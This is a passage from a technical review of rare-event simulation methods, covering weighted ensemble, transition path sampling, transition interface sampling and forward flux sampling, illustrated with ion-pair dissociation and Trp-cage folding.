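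Aristoff and Zuckerman (2018), in *Optimizing weighted ensemble sampling of steady states*, split the variance into a part from resampling and a part from the random motion between resamplings. The resampling part is small when all the walkers in a bin have similar chances of success, because it then hardly matters which ones survive. Narrower bins help, but they spread a fixed number of walkers over more bins. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to text, proves that subdividing bins can't raise the lowest achievable variance. The proof assumes the best possible allocation of walkers, which depends on future chances of success that a user doesn't know in advance.

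### The Hill relation

Weighted ensemble usually obtains a rate by recycling. Whenever a walker reaches B, the user ends it and starts a new walker in A with the same weight. The total weight stays at 1, and after a while the flow of weight into B settles to a steady value J, measured per unit of time. The Hill relation connects this flow to the mean first passage time, the average time that a system starting in A takes to reach B:

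J = 1/(mean first passage time)

To see why, imagine a single system that returns to A each time it reaches B. If the trip takes 1,000 seconds on average, the chance that the system arrives in B during any given second is 1/1,000. The walkers represent the probability distribution of such a system long after its start, so the expected weight that arrives in one second is also 1/1,000. All the weight belongs to trajectories that were in A more recently than in B, so J is also the rate constant. For two molecules that bind, the user divides J by the concentration in the simulated volume to get a rate that can be compared with experiments.

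*Weighted ensemble* (Aristoff, Copperman and colleagues, 2022) describes the relation as a way to calculate a small flow instead of a long time. Measuring a small flow can take far less simulated time. In Huber and Kim's one-dimensional example, the mean first passage time was 28,100 time units, but fluctuations in the flow died out within about 0.3 units. Their largest runs shared a budget of 160 million steps among about 3,900 walkers, enough to follow each walker for only about four time units.

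The rate comes from averaging the flow over time. The walkers in successive intervals are not independent, because repeated resampling has linked them, but Aristoff (2019) proved in *An ergodic theorem for the weighted ensemble method* that such time averages still converge to the correct value.

### The slow approach to steady state

At the start of a simulation all the weight is usually in A, so nothing reaches B for a while, and the flow then rises gradually. An average that includes this period underestimates the rate. This period can be long if the system tends to linger in intermediate states, because weight accumulates in them slowly. Zuckerman notes in *Overview of Weighted Ensemble Simulation* that most systems worth studying with the method have such states. Users therefore plot the estimated rate against time. *WEDAP* (2024), which presents a plotting program for these simulations,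 treats the levelling-off of this curve as a primary sign of convergence.

One way to shorten the wait is to measure how often walkers move between each pair of bins, calculate the steady-state weight of every bin from these frequencies, and adjust the walkers' weights to match. But the frequencies are correct only if the walkers inside each bin are distributed as they would be in the steady state. If the system has a slow motion that the bins do not track, this condition can fail, and the calculated rate will then be wrong.

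A user who only wants the probability of reaching B by a fixed time can avoid the problem. As Zuckerman explains, the original algorithm reproduces the distribution that many ordinary runs would have at any given moment, even if the system has slow motions that the bins ignore. The user adds up the weight that has reached B by the fixed time. The probability that an AI agent succeeds in one attempt with a limited budget is of this kind, so estimating it requires neither recycling nor a steady state.

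### Correcting for the duration of transitions

DeGrave and colleagues developed a correction that makes use of the early part of a simulation. It relies on the event duration, which is the time a successful trajectory takes to cross from A to B after it leaves A for the last time. Suppose that successful crossings begin at a constant rate k and that H(t) is the fraction of crossings that take no longer than t. At time t after the start, the only crossings that can be arriving are those that take no longer than t, so the flow into B is

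J(t) = k × H(t)

Adding up the flow over a simulation of length t_max gives the total weight F that has arrived. The rate is therefore

k = F / ∫ H(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to t_max.

The uncorrected method divides F by t_max. If every crossing takes exactly 6 nanoseconds and the simulation lasts 10, arrivals are possible only during the last 4, so the uncorrected rate is 40% of the true one. The integral of H is 4 nanoseconds, so the corrected formula gives the right rate.

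The user has to estimate H from the crossings recorded in the simulation, which include too many short ones. If half of all crossings take 2 nanoseconds and half take 6, a 10-nanosecond simulation will on average record twice as many short crossings as long ones, because a short crossing can begin at any time in the first 8 nanoseconds and still finish, while a long one must begin in the first 4. DeGrave and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of recorded crossings of each duration by the length of time in which such a crossing could have begun and still finished.

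They call the method the RED scheme, for "rate from event durations", and tested it on three processes. For a change of shape in an engineered calcium sensor, the corrected estimate matched the rate from direct simulation after a quarter of the data. The uncorrected estimate began to level off after three quarters and was still too low by a factor of two. For barnase and barstar, the correction improved efficiency by at least 25%, although there was only one simulation and so no error estimate. The correction made little difference for a sodium and a chloride ion coming together in water, because the flow in that system reached its steady value almost at once.

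The correction cannot account for crossings longer than the simulation. If 20% of crossings take longer than t_max, the corrected rate will be about 20% too low. DeGrave and colleagues recommend checking whether the most common duration keeps changing as more data come in. For barnase and barstar, the most common duration was about 6 nanoseconds, close to half the simulation's length, and began to stabilise only after three quarters of the run.

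### Shared ancestry and variation between runs

As in forward flux sampling, successful trajectories often share ancestors, so a thousand arrivals in B may contain much less information than a thousand independent transitions. Zuckerman suggests that it might take 10, 100 or even 1,000 sampled trajectories to get one that is effectively independent. If a crossing lasts 10 nanoseconds, ten independent crossings require at least 100 nanoseconds of simulation. If each independent crossing takes 100 sampled trajectories, the minimum rises to 10 microseconds.

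Shared ancestry also makes it hard to judge the error from a single simulation. Huber and Kim estimated it by drawing many artificial data sets at random from the recorded flow and measuring how much their averages varied. This works if the run is several times longer than the time over which the flow is correlated with itself. Zuckerman warns that in a difficult system the resulting error bars may be too small, and recommends comparing more than two independent simulations.

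Independent simulations of the same process can give very different rates. In *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management*, Ryu, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated the folding of a small protein, NTL9, in a solvent with friction similar to water's. They sorted walkers into 54 bins by how far the protein's shape was from the folded one, with up to four walkers in each bin. Six of the 20 simulations produced no folding, and the rates from the other 14 spanned 35 orders of magnitude.

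An unbiased method can produce such results. If 99 simulations in 100 give a rate near zero and one gives 100 times the true rate, the average is correct, but almost every estimate is far too low. A user who runs five simulations will probably get five low values that agree well with one another.

The usual formulas for error bars do not work well on such data either. Suppose five simulations give success probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. Their mean is 0.00022 with a standard error of 0.00020, so an interval of two standard errors on each side runs from −0.00017 to 0.00061. Mostofian and Zuckerman (2018), in *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data*, point out that standard errors often produce impossible negative limits. They also urge caution with bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed values. Its averages can never exceed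 the highest value observed, so they cannot reflect the possibility of a rare simulation with a much higher rate.

### Fixed times and interfaces

Weighted ensemble resamples at fixed times rather than at interfaces. This makes it easier to combine with existing simulation programs, which only need to stop and restart at set times. It also lets a walker jump over several bins at once, which forward flux sampling does not allow. But a walker can enter a new bin and fall back before the next check, and that progress goes unused. Zuckerman therefore advises a short τ, as long as the checks take little time compared with the simulation.

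Weighted ensemble also saves computation because it doesn't have to follow every failed run back to A. A walker that falls back joins the walkers in a lower bin and may merge with one of them.

The best coordinate also differs. Ryu and colleagues explain that the ideal interfaces for methods that count paths to B are surfaces of equal committor. A weighted ensemble simulation with recycling measures a flow over time, and its ideal bins group configurations with the same average time to reach B. The two orderings are similar when there is a single barrier, but they can differ when there are several, because the average time depends most on the highest barrier and the committor depends most on the barrier farthest from B.

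### Choosing bins and walkers in recent work

Ryu and colleagues used this principle to improve their simulations of NTL9. They first ran weighted ensemble with ordinary bins and used the results to build an approximate model of how the protein moves between many small clusters of configurations. They used the model to estimate the average time to reach the folded state from each cluster, and how much this time tends to change during one interval τ. They then grouped clusters with similar times into bins, and concentrated walkers where the system spends much of its time and the estimated time to fold changes quickly. In a simple example with one barrier, this places most of the bins on the uphill side.

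With the optimised bins, all ten simulations of NTL9 in the high-friction solvent produced folding, and the range of estimated rates fell from 35 orders of magnitude to 12, which is still far too wide for a single simulation to give a useful rate. The optimised bins had no clear benefit in a low-friction solvent, where four of five simulations with ordinary bins produced folding, compared with three of five and two of five for two versions of the optimised bins. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the interval of 100 picoseconds may have been too short for that system. The approximate model also depends on the first set of simulations, and they know of no check that would reveal an important route those simulations had missed.

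Other recent studies use simpler ways of choosing bins. *Molecular simulations reveal intricate coupling between agonist-bound β-adrenergic receptors and G protein* (2025), for example, followed a signalling molecule leaving its receptor, checking the walkers every 50 picoseconds and placing bins automatically as the simulation proceeded. Ryu and colleagues note that such schemes are designed to produce transitions, not to minimise the variance of the rate. Bogetti, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from a Ligand-Unbinding Stress Test for Weighted Ensemble Simulations*, developed a related method without bins after studying a molecule that takes seconds to leave its protein.

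Fixed bins remain in use where there are enough walkers to fill them. *Rectifying AI-generated protein structure ensembles for equilibrium using physics-based computations* (2026) describes simulations with 400 bins and a target of eight walkers in each, which ran for a week on eight graphics processors. The simulations were meant to find the equilibrium distribution of protein shapes, and the researchers adjusted the weights afterwards to bring them closer to that distribution.

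A single coordinate may not capture the process. For a complex of three molecules, *Assessing the Stability of Molecular Glues with Weighted Ensemble Simulations* (2026) reports using an algorithm called REVO, which copies and merges walkers to increase the differences between them. The user has to define a distance between configurations but doesn't need to divide a coordinate into bins. Another approach is to learn the coordinate during the simulation.

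Calculations made after the simulation can also introduce errors. *Markov State Models with Weighted Ensemble Simulation* (2025) examines a bias that merging causes when researchers use weighted ensemble data to build a model of transitions between states. The proof that resampling is unbiased covers averages over the weighted walkers, but not necessarily every model later fitted to their trajectories.

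## Transition path sampling: two ions separating in water

Transition path sampling starts with one complete trajectory between two states and repeatedly alters it to produce others. It doesn't need a progress coordinate, so researchers can use it before anyone knows how a transition happens. *Kinetic Pathways of Ion Pair Dissociation in Water* (Geissler, Dellago and Chandler, 1999) applied it to a sodium ion and a chloride ion separating in water. In state A the ions touch, and in state B water separates them.

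### The distance between the ions

The natural progress coordinate is the distance between the ions. *Solvent Dynamics In Ion Pair Dissociation* explains that the process seems simple because this distance is the only coordinate of the dissolved pair itself, and all the others describe the water. Plotted against distance, the free energy peaks at about 3.6 ångströms in one common model of water, and this peak looks like the transition state.

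Transition state theory, the simplest form of the Bennett–Chandler calculation, assumes that a trajectory crossing the peak never turns back. With the distance between the ions as the coordinate, it predicts that they stay in contact for about 3 picoseconds. Geissler and colleagues found that they stay in contact for about 20, so the theory overestimates the rate of separation nearly sevenfold.

Geissler and colleagues attributed the difference to free-energy barriers in the water itself, which a plot of free energy against ion distance leaves out, rather than to water molecules often knocking the ions back over the peak.

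### The committor test

If the peak really is the transition state, configurations with the ions at that distance should be equally likely to go either way. *Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation and interpretable analysis* (2025) describes how to test this, using a simulation with 2,048 water molecules:

1. Hold the ions near the peak with an artificial spring while the water moves freely, and store many configurations. This study stored 7,600, with distances between 3.2 and 4.3 ångströms.
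2. Remove the spring and launch 100 runs of one picosecond from each configuration, drawing new random velocities every time.
3. Record the fraction of runs that reach the separated state. This fraction estimates the configuration's committor.
4. Plot a histogram of the committors.

A good coordinate would give a single peak at 0.5, but the histogram in the 1999 study had two peaks. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026) reports that such peaks lie near 0 and 1, so in most configurations at the supposed transition distance, the ions were already either almost certain to separate or almost certain to come together. The average committor of these configurations could still be 0.5, so the test needs the whole histogram.

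Whether the ions separated depended on how the water was arranged. The true transition states on the paths that Geissler and colleagues sampled covered a broad range of ion distances. In one proposed mechanism, a water molecule attached to the sodium ion first moves towards the chloride ion, making room for more water to enter.

In *NaCl Dissociation Explored Through Predictive Power Path Sampling Analysis*, Wilke, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared paths that led to separation with paths that returned to the paired state. The successful paths tended to start with more water molecules touching both ions. The sodium ion's sixth-closest water molecule usually started in the outer of two layers of water around the ion. For the ions to separate, that molecule also had to move into the inner layer, which it mostly did from the side opposite the chloride ion.

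Knowing the water's role does not necessarily make the rate easier to calculate, because a coordinate can predict the outcome well and still be a poor choice for a Bennett–Chandler calculation. That calculation multiplies the rate from transition state theory by a transmission coefficient to correct for trajectories that turn back, and a small coefficient is hard to measure accurately. Mullen, Shea and Peters (2014), in *Transmission coefficients, committors, and solvent coordinates in ion-pair dissociation*, found that trajectories recrossed even a dividing surface made up of configurations with a committor of 0.5. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.29 for the ion distance and about 0.07 for a coordinate that predicted the committor better.

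### The weight of a path

For a trajectory with configurations x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, the weight is

P(path) = ρ(x₀) × p(x₀→x₁) × p(x₁→x₂) × … × p(xₙ₋₁→xₙ)

if it starts in A and ends in B, and zero otherwise. Here ρ(x₀) is the stationary probability of the first configuration and each p is the probability of one simulation step. A configuration includes velocities as well as positions. The aim is to collect paths in proportion to these weights, as a very long direct simulation would.

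The method starts from one successful path. An ordinary simulation of the ions soon produces one, since they separate within tens of picoseconds. For a rarer event, the user can force a transition, for example by heating the system or pulling the molecules apart. The forced path may be very atypical, so the user discards sampled paths until they no longer resemble it.

### Shooting moves and the acceptance rule

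A shooting move makes a new path from the current one:

1. Choose a random point on the current path.
2. Change the velocities at that point, slightly or completely.
3. Run the system forward from there until it reaches A or B. Then run it backward in time, by reversing the velocities and simulating forward, until it again reaches A or B.
4. Reject the result if it does not lead from A to B. Otherwise accept it with the probability given below.
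5. After a rejection, count the current path once more. Then repeat from step 1.

The acceptance probability has to make moves between any two paths equally frequent in both directions once the sampling has settled. This is detailed balance again, but here it applies to the random walk from path to path. If gen(old→new) is the probability that a move proposes the new path, the usual choice is

acceptance = min[1, P(new) × gen(new→old) / (P(old) × gen(old→new))]

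Most of this expression cancels if the system's own motion is reversible in time. Reversibility lets the user rewrite the weight of a path as the stationary probability of the shooting point, multiplied by the probabilities of the run backward from it and the run forward from it. A shooting move generates the two runs with exactly these probabilities. If the random change of velocities is symmetric, as van Erp explains, only two factors remain:

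acceptance = min[1, (ρ(new point)/ρ(old point)) × (old length/new length)]

The first factor comes from the Boltzmann distribution. A change that raises the energy of the shooting point by the thermal energy θ multiplies the acceptance probability by exp(−1), or 0.37. This factor drops out if the user draws completely new velocities from the thermal distribution, as Wilke and colleagues did.

The length factor is needed because a move picks any given point on a 1,000-step path with probability 1/1,000, but on a 2,000-step path with probability 1/2,000. Without it, moves from the short path to the long one would be too frequent by a factor of two. The user can save time by drawing the random number that decides whether to accept the new path before generating that path. If the current path has 1,000 steps and the number is 0.4, any new path longer than 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 steps would be rejected,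 so the run can stop there.

The acceptance rule is easy to get wrong because each version of the shooting move requires its own. *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024) found that two established versions needed amended acceptance criteria. A wrong rule can produce paths in the wrong proportions even when every path looks physically correct.

### Two-way and one-way shooting

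The move described above is two-way shooting, which replaces the whole path. One-way shooting keeps the part of the path on one side of the chosen point and simulates the other side again with fresh random numbers. *Practical and conceptual path sampling issues* (Bolhuis and Dellago, 2015) gives approximate success probabilities for a shot from a point with committor p: p(1 − p) for a two-way shot, p for a forward shot and 1 − p for a backward shot.

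| Committor at the shooting point | Two-way shot | Forward shot | Backward shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Two-way shooting works best near the transition state. On a long path over a rough energy landscape, up to 90% of the points may lie where the system is much more likely to reach one state than the other, and most two-way shots then fail. *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning* (2026) describes some newer methods that learn the committor during sampling and use it to guide the sampling.

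One-way shooting in a randomly chosen direction succeeds half the time on average, whatever the committor. This average makes the method look more effective than it is, because near A nearly all the successes are backward shots, which replace only the short stretch of path between A and the shooting point.

The acceptance rate can also be too high in two-way shooting, since a tiny change of velocity gives a path that is almost sure to succeed but hardly differs from the last one. Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler (1999) found that sampling was most efficient when about 40% of moves were accepted.

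### Signs that the sampling is stuck

Bolhuis and Dellago recommend drawing a sampling tree, which shows each accepted path as a horizontal line and marks the part that is new. When sampling works well, forward shots often start from sections that earlier backward shots produced, and vice versa, until nothing of the first path remains. They also show a tree in which many shots succeeded at both ends but the middle of the path never changed. All those paths crossed the barrier in exactly the same way, so they gave no more information about the crossing than a single path would.

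Loose definitions of A and B cause a different failure. Suppose a coordinate normally varies between 0 and 0.4 in A and between 0.6 and 1 in B. A trajectory from A may reach 0.6 and go straight back without making the transition. If the user counts 0.6 as B, the sampling will accept this trajectory, and later paths may never leave the neighbourhood of A. Bolhuis and Dellago suggest much stricter limits, such as 0 to 0.05 for A and 0.95 to 1 for B. A trajectory that has really arrived in B will soon enter the stricter range anyway.

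Intermediate states can trap paths too. If the system stays in one for much longer than a crossing takes, the paths become very long and most of the computing time is spent simulating the wait. The user can treat each intermediate as a state and sample the transitions between every pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten states make 45. A variant that samples transitions among all the states together avoids this growth.

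Poor sampling is hardest to notice when a transition has several separate routes. A molecule may cross a membrane at different places, and a path through one place can't always be changed gradually into a path through another, because some of the paths in between would fail to cross. The sampling tree will then look normal even though every path follows the same route. Starting several independent series from very different first paths helps to reveal the problem. If each series stays on its first route, the proportions of the routes are unknown.

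### Why a rate needs a progress coordinate

Shooting moves give only the relative weights of successful paths. Two systems could have the same path ensemble even if one makes the transition every second and the other once a year. Calculating a rate also requires the total weight of the successful paths as a fraction of the weight of all trajectories that start in A, and a sample without failures does not provide that fraction.

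The original method defines C(t) as the probability that a system which is in A at time 0 is in B at time t. For times longer than a crossing but much shorter than the average wait, C(t) grows in proportion to time:

C(t) ≈ k × t

where k is the rate constant. For a rare transition this is a very small number. To calculate it, the user first samples paths that start in A and may end anywhere, then shrinks the permitted end region in steps until only B is left. Each step measures the fraction of paths that still qualify, and multiplying these fractions gives C. The progress coordinate comes in here, because it defines the series of shrinking regions.

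Van Erp describes this procedure as time-consuming, since every path must be long enough for C(t) to reach steady growth. The ions are an awkward example because the time they take to cross between states is not much shorter than the time they wait before crossing. Wilke and colleagues found that the rate depended weakly on where they drew the boundary of B, and considered the process a borderline rare event.

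### Transition interface sampling

Transition interface sampling calculates the rate by multiplying the flux out of A by a product of stage probabilities, a formula that forward flux sampling later adopted. The two methods estimate these probabilities differently. For each interface λᵢ, transition interface sampling uses shooting moves to sample paths that leave A, cross λᵢ at least once and end in either A or B. The fraction of these paths that also cross λᵢ₊₁ is the estimate of pᵢ.

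The ensemble for λ₃ includes paths that reach λ₃ and then return to A. Transition path sampling between A and B alone leaves out these failures, and their share is part of what the user wants to know. If a shooting move gives a path that never reaches λ₃, the user rejects it and counts the old path again.

Van Erp reports that the best spacing lets about one path in five reach the next interface. Following each path all the way to A or B takes little more computation than stopping it at the next interface, because the 80% that don't reach it must return to A anyway. It also lets the user place λᵢ₊₁ after seeing how far the paths in the ensemble for λᵢ go.

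Wilke and colleagues used the ion distance as their coordinate, even though it is a poor reaction coordinate. They put interfaces at 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.1 and 7.0 ångströms, aiming for a success probability between 0.2 and 0.5 at each stage. The last interval is much wider than the others because it lies beyond the barrier. The calculation took eight days on 24 processor threads and produced 48,378 different accepted paths in the interface ensembles, of which 3,207 were complete separations.

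### Exchanging paths between interfaces

The replica-exchange form runs the ensembles side by side, with occasional attempts to swap paths between neighbours. Every path in the ensemble for λ₄ has crossed λ₃, so it is also valid in the ensemble for λ₃. The swap therefore succeeds if the path from the λ₃ ensemble has crossed λ₄. With a stage probability between 0.2 and 0.5, 20% to 50% of the paths in the λ₃ ensemble have done so. The swap requires no new simulation.

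An additional ensemble contains paths that stay inside A. Exchanging one of these with a path in the first interface ensemble does require some simulation, because the user has to continue the path from inside A forward across the boundary and extend the interface path backward into A. These exchanges give the later ensembles paths with new starting segments.

Swaps help most when there are several routes across the barrier. A path that has crossed by one route can move down through the ensembles to the first interface, where shooting moves change it easily because it only has to leave A. It can then move up again by another route. This series of changes would be very unlikely if every path had to reach B.

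The drawback is the size of the calculation. Bolhuis and Dellago note that a system with many states can need hundreds of interfaces, and that paths of different lengths take different times to generate, so some processors sit idle while others finish.

### Revising the beginning of a path

Forward flux sampling never changes a stored configuration after moving on to the next stage. In transition interface sampling, a backward shot can replace the beginning of a path that has already reached a late interface, so the early part of the path is resampled to be consistent with the later part.

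Consider a pair of ions for which 99% of crossings of the first interface occur with an unfavourable arrangement of water and lead to B with a probability of one in a million. The other 1% have a favourable arrangement and a probability of one in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

and the favourable crossings account for 91% of it. A forward flux calculation that stores 50 crossings has a 61% chance of storing no favourable one, because 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.61. If the arrangement persists, all later stages then start from the unfavourable kind, and the result will be about 11 times too low. With 1,000 stored crossings, about ten will be favourable, which avoids the disaster but still leaves an error of about 30%.

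Transition interface sampling does not rely on that initial stock. Van Erp notes that it can give the right answer even if the paths that reach the last interface start from points the first simulation in A never visited. He also cites practical cases where forward flux sampling significantly underestimated rates. Bolhuis and Dellago therefore recommend transition interface sampling for systems that obey detailed balance.

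However, forward flux sampling is simpler to program, rejects no paths and produces more paths from the same amount of computing, though van Erp expects it to save only a factor of two or three in simulation steps. Allen and colleagues note that it generates each new path from scratch, so it may explore a wider range of routes than a method that modifies existing paths. But it can also waste computing on dead ends.

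### Systems without detailed balance

Shooting moves depend on detailed balance in two ways. The acceptance rule contains the ratio of the stationary probabilities of two shooting points, which is unknown for a nonequilibrium system. The backward run is also correct only if a reversed trajectory is as probable as the original. This condition fails in the genetic switch, so backward shots would generate the wrong beginnings for the trajectories.

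One-way forward shots remain valid because they generate each new ending with the probability it has in the system itself. With forward shots alone, however, the beginning of a path changes only if a shot starts early, where success is very unlikely. A shot from the first point is another attempt at the whole transition, with the same tiny chance of success as in direct sampling.

Crooks and Chandler (2001), in *Efficient transition path sampling for nonequilibrium stochastic dynamics*, solved this by sampling the random numbers behind a path, its noise history. For a particle pushed about by random forces, one step of the simulation is

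xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + F(xₜ)·Δt + s·ξₜ

where F is the systematic force divided by the friction, Δt the length of a step, s the strength of the noise and ξₜ a random number from a bell curve. The starting point and the list of ξ values determine the whole path. To make a new path, the user can replace one value in the list with a fresh draw, keep all the others and run the simulation forward again from that step. If the new path still ends in B, the user accepts it. The acceptance rule needs no further factor for paths of fixed length, because the new value comes from the same bell curve as the old one.

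Keeping the later random numbers lets us change the beginning of a path without losing its end. After an ordinary forward shot, the particle would need a new run of lucky pushes to reach B. With the old random numbers, it gets the same pushes as before, from a slightly different position. If the forces shrink any difference between the two paths by 1% per step, only about 5% of it remains after 300 steps. In a system whose forces magnify small differences, the new path soon diverges from the old one, and keeping the random numbers no longer helps it reach B.

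Crooks and Chandler tested the method on a particle with two stable positions in a force field without detailed balance, and could use much weaker noise than conventional techniques allowed. The weight of a path still includes the probability of its first point, but this cancels out if every path starts from the same place. Researchers have also applied path sampling to generated text, which meets this condition when every text continues the same prompt. Changes to the noise history, like the original shooting moves, produce only successful paths, so calculating how often the transition happens still requires a series of regions or interfaces.

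## A poorly chosen progress coordinate: the folding of Trp-cage

Trp-cage is an artificial protein of 20 amino acids that folds in about 4 microseconds, which is very fast for a protein. Lecture slides by Bolhuis (2008) describe simulating it in atomic detail, surrounded by 2,800 water molecules. Simulations that began with the unfolded protein never crossed the barrier to the folded state, even with copies running at higher temperatures, so the researchers turned to path sampling.

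Juraszek and Bolhuis (2008), in *Rate constant and reaction coordinate of Trp-cage folding in explicit water*, calculated the protein's folding and unfolding rates with transition interface sampling. The folding rate agreed reasonably well with experiment, but the unfolding rate was ten times too high. When they recomputed the rates with forward flux sampling, they found a discrepancy of four orders of magnitude.

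The tenfold error in the unfolding rate may come from the simulated forces rather than the sampling. In a two-state system, the ratio of the folding and unfolding rates determines how much of the protein is folded. If only the unfolding rate is ten times too high, the simulated folded state is too unstable by θ ln 10, or about 2.3 times the thermal energy θ. A small error in the forces could cause this, and no sampling method would correct it. But such an error would affect both methods alike, so it can't explain why they disagree.

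Juraszek and Bolhuis thought the progress coordinate was the probable cause, because forward flux sampling is more sensitive to a poor coordinate than transition interface sampling is. They then compared many candidate coordinates and found that the best description of the transition combined two distances from the folded shape, one for the protein's helix and one for the whole protein.

Two years later, *Kinetics and mechanism of the unfolding native-to-loop transition of Trp-cage* (Velez-Vega, Borrero and Escobedo, 2010) applied forward flux sampling to the unfolding of the same protein, with a coordinate improved in successive rounds. The calculated rate agreed well with experiment, although it was the rate of reaching a partly unfolded "loop" state, and the measured rate was for unfolding. The trajectories passed through the same region as those from the earlier path sampling studies.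 Forward flux sampling can therefore handle Trp-cage, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinate, because Velez-Vega and colleagues also optimised the stages and used a new variant of the method that keeps the number of partial paths steady.

### How a hidden variable misleads the calculation

A hidden variable is anything that affects the chance of success but that the progress coordinate leaves out. In a folding protein, the coordinate might measure how compact the chain is and ignore whether the helix has formed. Van Erp writes the probability of reaching B from the first interface as an average over the hidden variable, which for separate values h becomes

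P(reach B) = Σ (share of crossings with value h) × (chance of reaching B given h)

Forward flux sampling has trouble when the common values of h have almost no chance of success and the promising values are rare. It stores configurations as they arrive, so most of its stored configurations have the common values, while nearly all of the true probability of success comes from the rare ones.

Suppose that only 2% of the configurations that arrive at an interface can continue, and that each of those reaches the next interface with probability 0.05. The true probability of reaching the next interface, averaged over all arrivals, is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A user stores 50 of the arriving configurations and launches so many trial runs from each that the choice of the 50 is the only source of error.

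| Stored configurations that can continue | Chance of this happening | Estimated onward probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.002 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.003 or more |

In 36% of calculations (0.98⁵⁰), none of the 50 stored configurations can continue, so running more trials from them doesn't help. Later stages can't correct this either, because their starting points all descend from the same 50 configurations. Even in the 37% of calculations that give the right probability, every later path descends from a single configuration at this interface, so the sample contains only one example of how the system got there.

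We can calculate the error with the formula for unequal starting points from the section on forward flux sampling. The variance U of the success probability among arrivals is 0.02 × 0.05² − 0.001², or 0.000049. With 50 stored configurations, the squared relative error is 0.000049 / (0.001² × 50), or 0.98, so the relative error is about 99%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 4,900 stored configurations, of which about 98 will be able to continue.

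A hidden variable does this much damage only if it changes slowly. If the helix could form and dissolve many times during one trial run, every stored configuration would have nearly the same chance of success, whatever the initial state of its helix. Placing interfaces very close together makes the problem worse because the hidden variable has less time to change between stages.

A coordinate whose interfaces were surfaces of equal committor would remove the problem. By definition, all configurations on an interface would then have the same chance of reaching B, so it wouldn't matter which ones the user stored.

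### Correct on average, wrong in a single calculation

Over many repeats, the estimates in the table average exactly 0.001, so forward flux sampling is unbiased in this example. The average has to include the calculations that died out. A user who discarded those as failed attempts would get 0.001/0.64, or about 0.0016, which is more than 50% too high.

Being correct on average is little help to someone who can run only one calculation. More than a third of such users would find no path forward, and about a quarter would get an estimate at least twice the true value.

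When a calculation dies out, the user at least knows something is wrong. It is more dangerous if the other 98% can also reach B by a much less likely route, as in the earlier ion-pair example, because the calculation then finishes normally and gives a plausible rate that is far too low.

Van Erp demonstrated this with a single particle in a valley with two wells separated by a barrier about 14θ high. He used the particle's position as the progress coordinate, as most researchers would. The friction was weak enough for the particle to keep its speed for some time, so the speed acted as a hidden variable. Each path-sampling calculation used 20,000 trajectories per interface. The reference value came from a Bennett–Chandler-type calculation, which is very accurate for such a simple system.

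| Method | Rate | Stated error | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 4% | |
| Transition interface sampling | 4.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% | 1.7 times too high |
| The same with replica exchange | 2.79 × 10⁻⁷ | 25% | 1.2 times too high |
| Forward flux sampling, starting run of 10 million steps | 1.23 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% | 20 times too low |
| Forward flux sampling, starting run of 4 million steps | 2.18 × 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 110 times too low |

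The two worst results have some of the smallest error bars. Van Erp marked these error bars as unreliable because he calculated them with the standard formula, which assumes that the stages are independent.

Real transitions in this system tend to begin with an unusually fast particle. At the first interface, the particle still needs nearly 14θ of energy to get over the barrier. The chance that a crossing has a kinetic energy above E is exp(−E/θ), so the fastest of the 5,260 crossings in the longer starting run would typically have had about 9θ. Because the run contained so few fast crossings, most of the simulated particles needed favourable random pushes to climb the barrier, which happens much less often. The shorter starting run contained even fewer fast crossings and gave a rate more than five times lower still.

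The error was visible in the forward flux paths, where particles started much too slowly. Because the barrier is symmetric, particles should on average be as fast on the way up as on the way down. Transition interface sampling did not have this problem, since its backward shots can give a path a faster start.

Van Erp concludes that adding weak noise to ordinary molecular dynamics to allow forward flux sampling works only where momentum has little effect. He expects energy to be a suitable coordinate for this particle, but does not know whether anyone can find such coordinates for complex systems. He also warns that weighted ensemble and other methods that only run forward have the same problem.

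Researchers differ on how much a poor coordinate matters. Hussain and Haji-Akbari count tolerance of an imperfect coordinate among the main advantages of forward flux sampling, as long as the coordinate is close enough to the true one. They also describe a two-dimensional test landscape on which the ordinary method, using only one dimension as its coordinate, could give rates more than ten times lower than a version that uses both. Hall and colleagues agree that the coordinate need not match the true one closely, but consider forward flux sampling more sensitive to the choice of coordinate than transition interface sampling. These views are compatible, since the error depends on how rare the promising configurations are, which the user usually doesn't know beforehand.

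### Coordinates that jump

A coordinate can also fail by changing too much in one step. For a crystal forming in a liquid, the coordinate is often the size of the largest crystalline cluster. If two clusters touch, this number may jump from 40 to 70 and skip any interfaces in between. Ordinary forward flux sampling cannot rigorously handle configurations that have skipped an interface.

Suppose B is ten levels above A. A trial run from any level has a probability of 0.1 of landing on the next level and 0.01 of landing two levels up. A route of ten single steps has a probability of 0.1¹⁰. Replacing two single steps with one double jump leaves the probability unchanged, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The 89 possible routes made of single steps and double jumps are therefore equally likely. A calculation that continues only from configurations that land on the next level includes just one of these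 routes, so its result is 89 times too low.

*Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters* (Haji-Akbari, 2017) introduced jumpy forward flux sampling, a version of the method that allows for jumps. It keeps every configuration that crosses an interface, however far beyond the interface it lands, and sorts the configurations by where they landed. Each path then has a jump history, the list of levels on which it landed. The rate is a sum over all possible histories, and each term is the flux from A to the first level on the list multiplied by the probabilities of the later moves. Without jumps, only one history remains and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

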